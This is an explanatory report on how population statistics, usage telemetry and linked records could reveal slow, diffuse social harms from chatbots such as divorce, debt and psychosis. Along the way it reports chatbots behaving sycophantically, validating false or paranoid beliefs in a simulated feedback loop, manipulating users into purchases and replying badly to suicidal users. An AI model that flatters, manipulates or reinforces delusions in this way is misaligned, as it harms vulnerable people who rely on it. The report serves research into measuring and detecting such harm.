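# Detecting slow, widespread social harms of conversational AI with population-level data

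## Slow, widely spread harm and how it might show in data

Chatbots are programs that answer people in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in 2022, and others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to look things up, to write, and to talk over a quarrel, a debt or a worry. Much of the public concern about them comes from individual tragedies. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life.

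A court can examine a case like that on its own by reading the conversations, hearing from the family and doctors, and asking whether the death would have happened anyway. Suppose that chatbots also lead one in a thousand couples to separate when they would otherwise have stayed together, or push a similar share of users a little further into debt. Nobody could identify those people. Couples separated before chatbots existed, and most of the affected ones would have a good explanation of their own for what went wrong. This kind of harm is *diffuse*, meaning that it is spread over many people and shows only as a change in rates, because no single case proves it.

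Diffuse harm is also easy to neglect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with input from more than 100 experts, points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

### The terms an investigator needs

The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs before any effect of chatbots. For the separating couples, it might be 10 separations a year for every 1,000 couples. *Exposure* is how much, how long and in what way a person uses chatbots. A person who asks for a recipe once a month and a person who spends two hours a night discussing a marriage are both "users", but their exposures are very different. Why someone first signed up is also a poor guide to their exposure. Mills Rodrigo describes one set of interviews with nine people who had gone through delusional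 spirals, over half of whom had come to the chatbot for practical work.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Nobody can observe it, so every method in this field estimates it. The *relative risk* is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the estimated rate they would have had without exposure. If 11 in 1,000 exposed couples separate and 10 would have separated anyway, the relative risk is 1.1.

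The usual problem with the estimate is a *confounder*, something that affects both chatbot use and the outcome and so produces a misleading link between them. Loneliness is an obvious candidate, because lonely spouses may talk to chatbots more and may also separate more, even if the chatbot has no effect. Some evidence supports this concern. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people's existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use.

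Last, a *leading indicator* is a measure that changes before the outcome of concern does, such as missed card payments before bankruptcy. Leading indicators tend to be less specific. For example, people miss payments because they have lost a job, but also because they went on holiday and forgot.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Three months earlier, Mills Rodrigo had reported a company figure of over 900 million for ChatGPT.

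Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) presents the most detailed public figures for the United States, from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily. About half use them at all, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), but Pew changed its question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. Another survey, cited by Mills Rodrigo, put weekly use alone at 52 percent. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure of about half for any use, and it suggests that even the crudest measure of exposure depends on who asks and how.

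How people use chatbots matters more here than how many use them. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42 percent of adults use them to search for information, 20 percent for medical advice, 13 percent for news, 10 percent for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that one in five adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support. In the same age group, 54 percent use chatbots to search for information, compared with 20 percent of people over 65. An effect on the whole population might therefore appear first among the young, but they also differ from older people in how often they marry, borrow and move house, which could make the effect harder to identify.

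### What researchers had established by 2026

Two broad reviews of the evidence published in 2026 found no proof of population-level harm. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislators, published the more recent one, *AI Chatbots*, in August. The report found "little scientific evidence" for general, population-level causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional or relational harms, but growing evidence that chatbot use and such harms occur together. It still recommended legislation, because some individual cases were severe and research is slow.

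The commission attributes the gap to the design of most studies, which have used small or unrepresentative samples and followed people for only days or weeks. Research on social media has had similar problems. JCOTS describes a 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and key studies on digital technology and adolescent well-being. The review found a small negative correlation, but many studies in the field were low quality and had measured people only once.

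Bengio and colleagues reached a similar position on companionship. Some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or that they have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but systematic studies are also lacking, so this does not show that chatbot use is safe.

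The same report has a more concrete finding on autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them, though it comes from medical AI rather than chatbots. Three months after clinicians began working with AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6 percent. Such a loss is easy to miss while clinicians are using the tool, because the tool compensates for it. Bengio and colleagues consider whether many small losses of this kind could add up to wider social effects. They call the possibility highly speculative and add that methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects do not yet exist.

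### From a conversation to an official record

If chatbots do cause diffuse harm, it will show up in data only when a conversation changes what a person does and that change leads to an event that someone records. The three chains of events below are hypothetical, and their delays are rough guesses at how long the steps would ordinarily take.

**Relationships.** A man asks a chatbot whether his wife was being unreasonable, and it sides with him. It has only his account, and chatbots tend towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. The only trace at this point is *telemetry*, the usage data that the chatbot company records within seconds of the reply.

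Over the next days and weeks he may take more of his complaints to the chatbot and fewer to his wife. Surveys and trials can detect a change at this stage, and JCOTS describes an experiment that did. It assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot interaction. Uncritical affirmation made later dealings with humans feel more effortful, and people who had talked to the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. The experiment supports this one step, but it leaves open whether such dissatisfaction lasts or ever becomes strong enough to end a marriage.

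Some months later, the couple might book counselling or begin living at separate addresses, both of which leave records. A divorce petition might follow a year or more after the first conversation. Court statistics on divorce are published later still, and they leave out unmarried couples.

**Finances.** A woman asks whether she should borrow money to buy a cryptocurrency. The question and answer enter the telemetry immediately. It then matters whether she checks the answer, and *automation bias*, the habit of relying on automated output and discounting evidence against it, may make her less likely to do so. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The participants were labelling data, which doesn't involve the dread that comes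 with a loan, so the result applies only loosely here. JCOTS also lists chatbots manipulating users into purchases against their own interest as a harm.

Within days or weeks she moves the money, and her bank records the transfer. Over the following months her card balance climbs and she misses a payment, which appears on her credit file. If she goes bankrupt, it may take several years. Financial decisions leave more records than romantic ones, with a date and an amount at nearly every step, but the bank's records contain no sign that a chatbot was involved.

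Before a chatbot is released, testers can measure how well it answers questions such as whether a vaccine caused a neighbour's illness. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or validating false beliefs. A chatbot can affect a user's beliefs within a single session. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those it suggested.

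Only repeated surveys of the same people over the following months, or perhaps changes in how they write, could show whether the shift in belief lasts beyond the first week. An official record, such as a missed vaccination in a health register, might appear a year or more later. Most beliefs never produce such a record, and a person can hold a badly distorted picture of the world for decades without one. The data must therefore come mostly from the middle of this chain, from sources such as repeated surveys.

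Chatbots change constantly, and JCOTS notes that a chatbot's performance in 2022 can differ significantly from that of the same product in 2024. This is a problem for all three chains, because by the time a divorce or a bankruptcy reaches the statistics, the version that contributed to it may no longer exist. That delay is why there is interest in leading indicators.

### A proposed feedback loop

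Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that a chatbot's influence on vulnerable people could build on itself, whereas the chains above treat it as a single push. (A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.) For example, a user voices a suspicion about a colleague. The chatbot tends to validate it, because its training rewarded answers that human raters liked. The user grows more certain and writes something stronger. The chatbot's next reply is based partly on that stronger message, so it leans further the same way. The researchers call this *bidirectional belief amplification*.

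They tested it in simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played users with varying degrees of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, instructed to adopt one of six personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the result concerns how the model adapts to a paranoid partner, not how people do. There is a little evidence from real conversations. Mills Rodrigo reports on analyses of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, in which user and chatbot both contributed to the delusions. But those 19 people had already come to harm, and such collections cannot show how often the loop starts or how often it fades. Psychiatric case counts have the same weakness.

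Dohnány and colleagues expect greater risk among people who are isolated or who have conditions such as psychosis, which can involve forming confident beliefs on little evidence. If they are right, harm would be close to zero for most users and large for a few, so the average across all users could look reassuring while the rate of harm in a small group rose.

### Indicators that can move either way

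Each of these chains can also lead to benefit. The chatbot might suggest that the husband apologise, work out what the loan would really cost, or explain accurately what the vaccine does. Some of the evidence for benefit is about as good as the evidence for harm. Bengio and colleagues report small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression from chatbots built for mental health care rather than general use. But benefits can fade. In one study that JCOTS describes, depression and anxiety had improved after two months of using such chatbots, but the gain was negligible after three.

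An investigator who collects only stories of chatbot-related divorce can find only harm, whereas rates of divorce or missed payments can also show benefit, because they can fall as well as rise. The direction of a change still needs interpreting. Counselling bookings might rise because more couples are in trouble or because chatbots keep recommending counselling, and a separation is good for someone with a violent partner.

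### Difference-in-differences

Rates change for many reasons, so a rise after chatbots arrive is weak evidence that chatbots caused it. A standard way to account for the other reasons is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in an affected group over the same period.

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

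Suppose a chatbot becomes available in a region called North, while a licensing dispute keeps it out of neighbouring South. These invented figures are separations per 1,000 couples in a year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| North (chatbot arrives) | 10 | 12 |
| South (no chatbot) | 9 | 10 |

The formula gives (12 − 10) − (10 − 9) = 1, suggesting that the chatbot added 1 separation per 1,000. Looking only at North's rise would give 2, which is too high because South's rate also rose by 1 without any chatbot, perhaps because rents went up everywhere. Comparing the two regions only afterwards would also give 2, because it ignores that North already had the higher rate at the start. If North's rate had risen only to 10.5, the formula would have given −0.5, a sign that the chatbot had kept some couples together.

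The calculation assumes that without the chatbot, North's rate would have risen by the same amount as South's, from 10 to 11. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*, and the 11 is the estimated counterfactual. If North's largest employer closed in the same year, the assumption fails and the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of the closure to the chatbot. The assumption is more believable if the two regions' rates moved together for several earlier years, but that cannot prove it.

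The regional figure also averages users with non-users. Suppose half of North's couples use the chatbot, both groups would otherwise have had the same rate, and the chatbot affects only users. Non-users then stay at 11 per 1,000, so users must be at 13 for the region to average 12. The relative risk is about 1.18 (13/11) for users but only 1.09 (12/11) for the region, and in real data, chance variation from year to year may be larger than that regional increase.

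## How large a harm must be before statistics reveal it

In the example of North and South, the chatbot's effect looked only half as large across the region as among its users, because half the couples did not use it. An investigator can use a short formula for this dilution to estimate how large a harm must be before official statistics could show it.

Call the rate without chatbots b, the exposed share of the population p, and the relative risk among exposed people RR. Unexposed people keep the rate b, and exposed people have the rate RR × b. The population rate is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

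population rate = (1 − p) × b + p × RR × b = b × (1 + p(RR − 1))

The proportional rise in the population rate is therefore p(RR − 1). In North, p was 0.5 and RR was 13/11, which gives 0.5 × 0.18, or 9 percent. If chatbots help people, RR is below 1 and the population rate falls.

The table below applies the formula to three of the shares that Pew Research Center found among American adults. The relative risks are invented.

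| Exposed share | Rise if RR = 1.1 | Rise if RR = 1.3 | Rise if RR = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (companionship) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4% |
| 10% (emotional support) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 50% (any use) | 5% | 15% | 50% |

If chatbots doubled the risk of a bad outcome only for people who use them for companionship, the harm to those people would be serious, but the national rate of that outcome would rise by just 4 percent.

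The formula holds only if exposed people would otherwise have had the same rate as everyone else. They may not have, since existing vulnerabilities seem to lead to heavier use. In that case p should be the exposed group's share of the cases that would have occurred anyway, which is larger than its share of people, so the effect is diluted less. If 5 percent of people are exposed and they already had twice everyone else's rate, they account for about 9.5 percent of cases. A relative risk of 1.3 then raises the population rate by 2.9 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

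### Divorce, where ordinary swings hide the rise

Suppose that conversational AI makes 5 percent of married couples 30 percent more likely to divorce, for instance because one partner talks over every quarrel with a chatbot. Total divorces would then rise by 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 percent. England and Wales had 105,704 final divorce orders in 2025 (Ministry of Justice, *Family Court Statistics Quarterly*, 2026), so a 1.5 percent rise would mean about 1,586 extra divorces a year.

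Some of the variation from year to year is chance. When events happen independently, their yearly count typically varies by about its square root, which is called one standard deviation. About 95 percent of years fall within two standard deviations of the average. The square root of 105,704 is about 325, so chance alone would seldom move the total by more than 650. The 1,586 extra divorces are nearly five standard deviations and would be easy to see if chance were the only obstacle.

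But divorces also rise and fall for reasons that affect many couples together, such as the cost of housing or a backlog in the courts. The Ministry of Justice's *Family court* (2026) lists the number of matrimonial cases started each year, nearly all of them divorces. From 2014 to 2025, that number changed by an average of about 4 percent a year, up or down, with changes ranging from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 13 percent. Eight of the eleven changes were larger than 1.5 percent. The rate of completed divorces can change even more. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported a 28 percent rise between 2022 and 2023, from 6.7 to 8.6 per 1,000 married men. A new law with longer waiting periods had lowered the 2022 count, so the rate could have risen this much without any change in how couples got on.

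Australia had a similar ordinary swing in 2025, when divorces rose 4.1 percent, from 47,216 to 49,158, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s divorce story is changing* (2026). The difference of 1,942 is about six times what chance would typically produce between two such years, so a standard test would call it highly significant. But the test rules out only chance, and chatbots are just one of many other possible explanations. Over the longer term, the divorce rate has fallen from 3.3 per 1,000 people aged 16 and over in 2005 to 2.2 in 2025. When a rate is already falling, a harm might slow the decline without ever causing a rise.

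Rearranging the formula shows that the smallest detectable relative risk is 1 plus the smallest detectable rise divided by p. Yearly changes in the English and Welsh series have a standard deviation of about 6 percent, so a single year's rise would need to reach about 12 percent to look unusual. That requires a relative risk of 3.4 if 5 percent of couples are exposed, or 1.24 if half are. A lasting rise is easier to detect than these figures suggest because several years of data can help, but exposure also tends to grow gradually, so a rise of 1.5 percent might arrive as 0.3 percent a year for five years.

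### Psychosis, where there are too few cases

Chance is the main obstacle to detecting changes in rare outcomes such as psychotic disorders, in which people lose touch with reality. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 177 studies and pooled those with enough data. It estimated 26.6 new cases a year for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 64.

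A region with 1.4 million people of that age would therefore have about 372 new cases in an average year. The standard deviation is the square root of 372, or about 19, so two standard deviations are about 39 cases, or 10 percent of the total. A rise of less than about 10 percent in a single year could not be distinguished from chance variation. By the formula, a 10 percent rise requires a relative risk of 3 if 5 percent of people are exposed, or 1.2 if half of them are.

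Collecting more cases makes smaller rises detectable, but progress is slow because chance variation, relative to the count, shrinks only with the square root of the count. Pooling five years of data lowers the smallest detectable rise from 10 percent to a little under 5 percent. To detect a rise of 1.5 percent, an analyst would need nearly 18,000 cases, which requires observing about 67 million people for a year.

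The analyst also needs an expected rate, and the international average is a poor guide to any one region. The 95 percent confidence interval around the pooled estimate runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or from 308 to 444 cases in the example region. The studies differed by much more than chance could explain, partly because they counted cases differently. Population registers, which cover all contacts within a health system, gave schizophrenia rates about two and a half times as high as studies that counted people when they first came to a service. A region that switched to a register could therefore appear to have an epidemic within a year. The region's own past rate, measured the same way throughout, is a safer baseline.

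### How subgroups and linked records improve the odds

Analysts can reduce dilution by studying groups in which exposure is concentrated. If chatbots doubled the risk of psychosis for the heaviest-using 5 percent of people in the same region, they would add about 19 cases to the 372. That is no more than one standard deviation, too few to distinguish from chance. Now suppose that all the heavy users are young adults, that they make up 20 percent of that age group, and that the age group would normally account for 93 of the 372 cases. Among young adults, the same 19 extra cases would be about two standard deviations, because the standard deviation is half as large, at just under 10 cases.

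The other age groups also become a comparison group. If a new diagnostic guideline raises recorded psychosis at every age, difference-in-differences can remove much of that rise. The method would suit divorce, since its largest swings come from laws and courts that affect all couples, but the published figures for England and Wales do not allow it. The guide to these statistics (ONS, 2026) explains that the records ONS receives do not include where couples live, and that the divorce process stopped collecting their ages in 2020. Small groups have drawbacks in other datasets too. For example, some data holders add random noise to protect privacy, which distorts small counts most.

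If an analyst knows which individuals use chatbots heavily, and can use record linkage to connect that to their later outcomes, they can compare exposed and unexposed people directly. This comparison shows the full relative risk, undiluted by non-users.

Linking exposure records to divorce records makes the same harm considerably easier to detect. At the 2023 rate of about 8.6 divorces per 1,000 married couples a year, 100,000 couples would have about 860 divorces. If 5 percent of the couples are exposed, with a relative risk of 1.3, exposure adds about 13 more. Without linkage, that excess is less than half of one standard deviation, which is 29 for the whole group. With linkage, the analyst can count divorces among only the 5,000 exposed couples, who would otherwise have had 43. One standard deviation is then between 6 and 7, so the excess is about two standard deviations. In general, linkage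 improves the ratio of signal to chance variation by a factor of 1/√p, where p is the share of couples exposed. That factor is about 4.5 here.

A swing that affects all couples also largely cancels out, since it moves both groups together, but confounding by something like loneliness does not. A crude measure of exposure can also reintroduce dilution. If only one in five people labelled heavy users has the relevant exposure, a true relative risk of 1.3 shrinks to 1.06 in the linked data.

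### A running alarm for slow changes

Checking each month or year separately wastes information. Seven months that are each slightly above the expected level may together indicate a real increase, even if none of them would stand out alone. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, where a machine may drift slowly out of adjustment.

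The analyst first sets three numbers. The expected count is 31 new cases a month in the psychosis example. The allowance is a small excess to ignore each month, usually about half the rise the analyst wants to catch. To catch a rise of 20 percent, or about 6 cases a month, a suitable allowance is 3. The alarm threshold in this example is 22.

Each month the analyst takes the new count, subtracts the expected count and the allowance (34 in total), and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum would fall below zero, it goes back to zero, so that a quiet year cannot build up credit that would later hide a rise. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches the threshold. In these invented figures, the true rate rises by about 20 percent from the third month:

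| Month | New cases | Cases − 34 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 29 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 38 | +4 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 39 | +5 | 7 |
| 6 | 36 | +2 | 9 |
| 7 | 41 | +7 | 16 |
| 8 | 35 | +1 | 17 |
| 9 | 40 | +6 | 23 (alarm) |

The highest monthly count is 41, which is within two standard deviations of 31, so checking each month separately would have flagged nothing. CUSUM signals an increase in the seventh month of the higher rate.

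A lower threshold detects a rise sooner but produces more false alarms. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 22 produces a false alarm about once in 25 years if nothing has changed, and it detects a lasting 20 percent rise after about seven months. Halving the threshold to 11 cuts the delay to about four months but produces a false alarm about every three years. Which is better depends on the response to an alarm. A false alarm every three years does little harm if it leads a researcher to read some case notes, but it does much more if it leads a government to restrict a product that helps people.

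Small effects are still slow to detect. With the threshold at 22, a lasting rise of 5 percent would take about five years on average to trigger the alarm, because the rise is smaller than the monthly allowance and so the sum keeps falling back. A second running sum of shortfalls can be used to detect benefits in the same way.

If an analyst never updates the expected count, population growth or a new clinic will set off alarms. But if the analyst keeps resetting it to the average of recent months, the expected count will rise along with a slow harm, and the alarm may never sound. The second mistake is probably worse for diffuse harms, since the method is meant to detect gradual change. A partial remedy is to base the expected count on years before most people used chatbots and adjust it only for known causes, such as a change in population.

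### Watching many indicators at once

Each indicator that analysts monitor adds another chance of a false alarm, yet they have reason to monitor many, from counselling bookings to missed payments, because nobody knows where a diffuse harm would show first. If a test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, an analyst who applies it to 40 unrelated indicators should expect two false alarms, and the probability of at least one is 87 percent. Splitting each indicator by sex and by five age groups raises the number of tests to 400 and the expected number of false alarms to about 20.

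The simplest correction for running many tests, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 40 indicators, each has to pass at 0.125 percent instead of 5 percent. This makes the tests less sensitive. In the psychosis region, the smallest detectable rise in a year goes from about 10 percent to about 17 percent. A milder approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. That suits a screening system, which aims to produce a short list for closer study and can tolerate a few false alarms. The analyst can then check the list against fresh data, for example from another country, where a chance result is unlikely to recur.

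These corrections work only if the analyst counts all the tests, including any run informally and forgotten. Even a single topic offers several measures and periods to choose from. In the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice, final divorce orders in England and Wales were 18 percent higher than a year earlier, while divorce applications were 5 percent lower. Over the whole year, final orders were about level with 2024. Someone could pick the first figure to argue that marriages were collapsing or the second to reassure the public.

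### Deciding in advance what to count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to limit this freedom. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, called SORT, which specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (what counts as harm) and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. Analysts can revise a question that turns out to be too narrow, which restores some of this freedom.

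Their main example concerns conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations per calendar year the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. One source is the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports and held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But such a count also rises when more people use chatbots or when journalists take more interest in them.

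No direct count exists of chatbot conversations that show suicidal planning or intent, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from partial sources. They estimated that the United States had about 34 million weekly chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and every month. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's assessments of its own models to estimate that chatbots replied badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

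The number of bad replies therefore grew, but their share of the relevant conversations fell from about 60 percent to about 33 percent. Under the framework, this combination counts as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. A trend is "escalating" if both grow, "concentrating" if exposure shrinks while harm per exposure grows, and "receding" if both shrink. After roughly allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 59 percent, "escalating" 10 percent, and "unclassifiable" 32 percent. The analyst is supposed to abstain, using the label "unclassifiable", when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100.

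The example shows why exposure belongs in the calculation, but its conclusion rests on limited data. The 0.15 percent is a single figure from October 2025, so the threefold growth in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The improvement in replies comes from one company's assessments of challenging conversations, where models may fail more often than usual. The example also counts chatbot replies, so it doesn't show what people did next. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that when harms are too diffuse or private for anyone to report, analysts need surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

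### A proxy that drifted

Comparing two periods also requires a measure that means the same thing in both. Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of a measure whose meaning changed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the level of flu in the United States from people's Google searches. Official figures, based on visits to doctors, took a week or two to appear, while search data were available almost at once. Investigators of chatbot harm would like to have a similarly early indicator.

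Google's engineers had compared about 50 million common search terms with past flu figures and kept those that matched best. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by accident. Searches about high school basketball matched well because the basketball season falls in winter. The engineers removed terms like that by hand, but some that remained may have tracked winter more than flu.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated about twice as much flu as the official figures showed. News coverage had probably led many healthy people to search for flu, and Google had also changed its search engine so that it suggested more health-related terms. The formula stayed the same even though the link between searching and being ill had changed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

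Chatbot data could drift for the same reasons. Suppose a company's software labels conversations in which users seem to be losing touch with reality. The number of labels could rise because the company updated the software, or because a news story led thousands of curious people to ask their chatbot about delusions. The standard remedy is to check the fast measure regularly against a slower one that analysts trust. Official flu figures arrived within weeks, and the errors still lasted more than one winter. Divorce or bankruptcy figures might not provide a check until years later, so a drifting indicator could mislead people for much longer.

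### Combining weak signals

An indicator too weak to show on its own whether a harm exists can still be useful when combined with others. The calculation is easiest in odds. A 10 percent probability that chatbots are straining relationships in some country means odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the harm is real divided by the probability of seeing it if the harm is not.

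Suppose that bookings for couples counselling rise and that more people tell a survey that chatbots cause quarrels at home. If each signal is three times as likely when the harm is real as when it isn't, and the two are independent, initial odds of 1:9 rise to 3:9 after the first signal and 9:9 after the second. Together, the two weak signals raise the probability that the harm is real from 10 to 50 percent.

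But a popular television documentary about chatbots and marriage may have led some couples to book counselling and others to complain in the survey. The second signal then adds no evidence beyond the first, so only one factor of three counts, the odds are 3 to 9, and the probability is 25 percent. If the documentary would have appeared whether or not the harm was real, neither signal is evidence and the probability should stay at 10 percent.

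Null results enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose the counselling signal would appear 60 percent of the time if the harm were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. If it fails to appear, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or one half, and the probability of harm falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. A flat national divorce total is much weaker evidence, because the total would probably stay flat even if the harm were real. If it would leave its normal range 6 percent of the time with the harm and 5 percent without it, a total within that range lowers the probability only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

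The starting figure of 10 percent is a judgement, and so are most likelihood ratios in this field. Researchers can more easily improve the independence of their sources, by choosing ones that would be misleading for different reasons. For example, bank records work well alongside surveys because a documentary can quickly change what people tell an interviewer but is unlikely to make them miss a loan payment.

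## What chatbot companies' usage data can show

Usage data and bank records have nearly opposite strengths. Usage data includes what the user and the chatbot wrote, but nothing that happens after the user closes the app. Only the companies hold this data, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few studies that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish.

### Turning conversations into a rate

To build an indicator from telemetry, an analyst first defines what to look for, such as signs of mania, and draws a random sample of conversations. A language model then classifies each one as a yes or a no. Companies leave nearly all of this reading to software to protect users' privacy. People label some of the same conversations by hand to estimate how often the model is wrong. The analyst divides the model's yes count by the number of users, messages or conversations, and repeats this every week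 or month to get a trend.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to apply 25 labels to more than 3 million conversations. The software first checked five broad labels, such as loneliness and possible dependence on the chatbot. It checked narrower ones, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name, only where a related broad label applied. This saves a lot of computing, because many conversations have little emotional content.

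The researchers compared "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, with a random group of voice mode users. Power users tended to trigger the labels more often. But among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered any given label rarely or never. A label appeared regularly only among the tenth of these users who triggered it most, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

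About 400 of the power users had also answered a survey. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional labels, so the labels reflect something that users recognise in themselves, but they don't show whether it harms them. The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. For most, the share of conversations with a given label stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose. OpenAI knew too little about these people to tell whether the chatbot or some event in their lives had caused the rise.

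### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known rates, including the 0.15 percent that Mengesha and colleagues used, come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

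The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. In the second row, the message figure is broader than the user figure because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million.

These numbers are large, but they are not estimates of harm, because people already in crisis may well turn to a chatbot since it is available at any hour. The international estimate of 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 adults a year, or 0.027 percent, is well below OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07 percent. But OpenAI's figure also covers mania, counts possible signs instead of diagnoses, and includes people who have been ill for years, so the gap between the two figures does not measure cases caused by ChatGPT.

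A trend would be more informative than rates from a single point in time, but OpenAI does not appear to have updated the rates since. It also warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

### Why most flags for a rare problem are wrong

Suppose that 0.07 percent of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier, meaning the software that assigns the labels, has a *sensitivity* of 90 percent if it flags 90 percent of those users. It has a *specificity* of 99 percent if it correctly leaves 99 percent of everyone else unflagged. Most people would call that a good classifier. Its results for a million users would look like this:

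| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, about 6 percent, are correct. The rest come from a 1 percent error rate among almost a million people with no signs. An analyst who treated every flag as correct would report a rate of 1.06 percent, 15 times the true rate.

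OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, but the post does not give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. However, if the published 0.07 percent was the raw share of users flagged, false flags cannot have exceeded 0.07 percent of users, so the specificity must have been at least about 99.93 percent. If 0.07 percent was not the raw share, OpenAI must have corrected the raw share in some way.

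A standard correction uses the *false-positive rate*, which is 1 minus the specificity:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.01062 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), which gives back 0.0007, or 0.07 percent. But the answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 0.95 percent instead of 1 percent, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of 0.13 percent, nearly twice as high. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check the conversations of about 160,000 unaffected users by hand.

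False positives also obscure trends. If the true rate doubled to 0.14 percent, the flagged share would rise only from 1.06 to 1.12 percent, an increase of about 6 percent. A software update that raised the false-positive rate from 1 to 1.1 percent would increase the flagged share by 9 percent, even if no one's mental health had changed.

Counting by user adds a further distortion. If one flagged message in a week is enough to count a user, people who write more are more likely to be counted by mistake. If 1 in 10,000 messages is wrongly flagged, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of nearly 10 percent. Heavy users would appear more distressed even if they were not. Phang and colleagues point out a similar bias for long conversations and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

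Missed cases are harder to find than false flags. In the table, 70 affected users are among 989,377 unflagged ones, so a person checking unflagged users at random would go through about 14,000 to find one. Few people are available to do this work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it already has.

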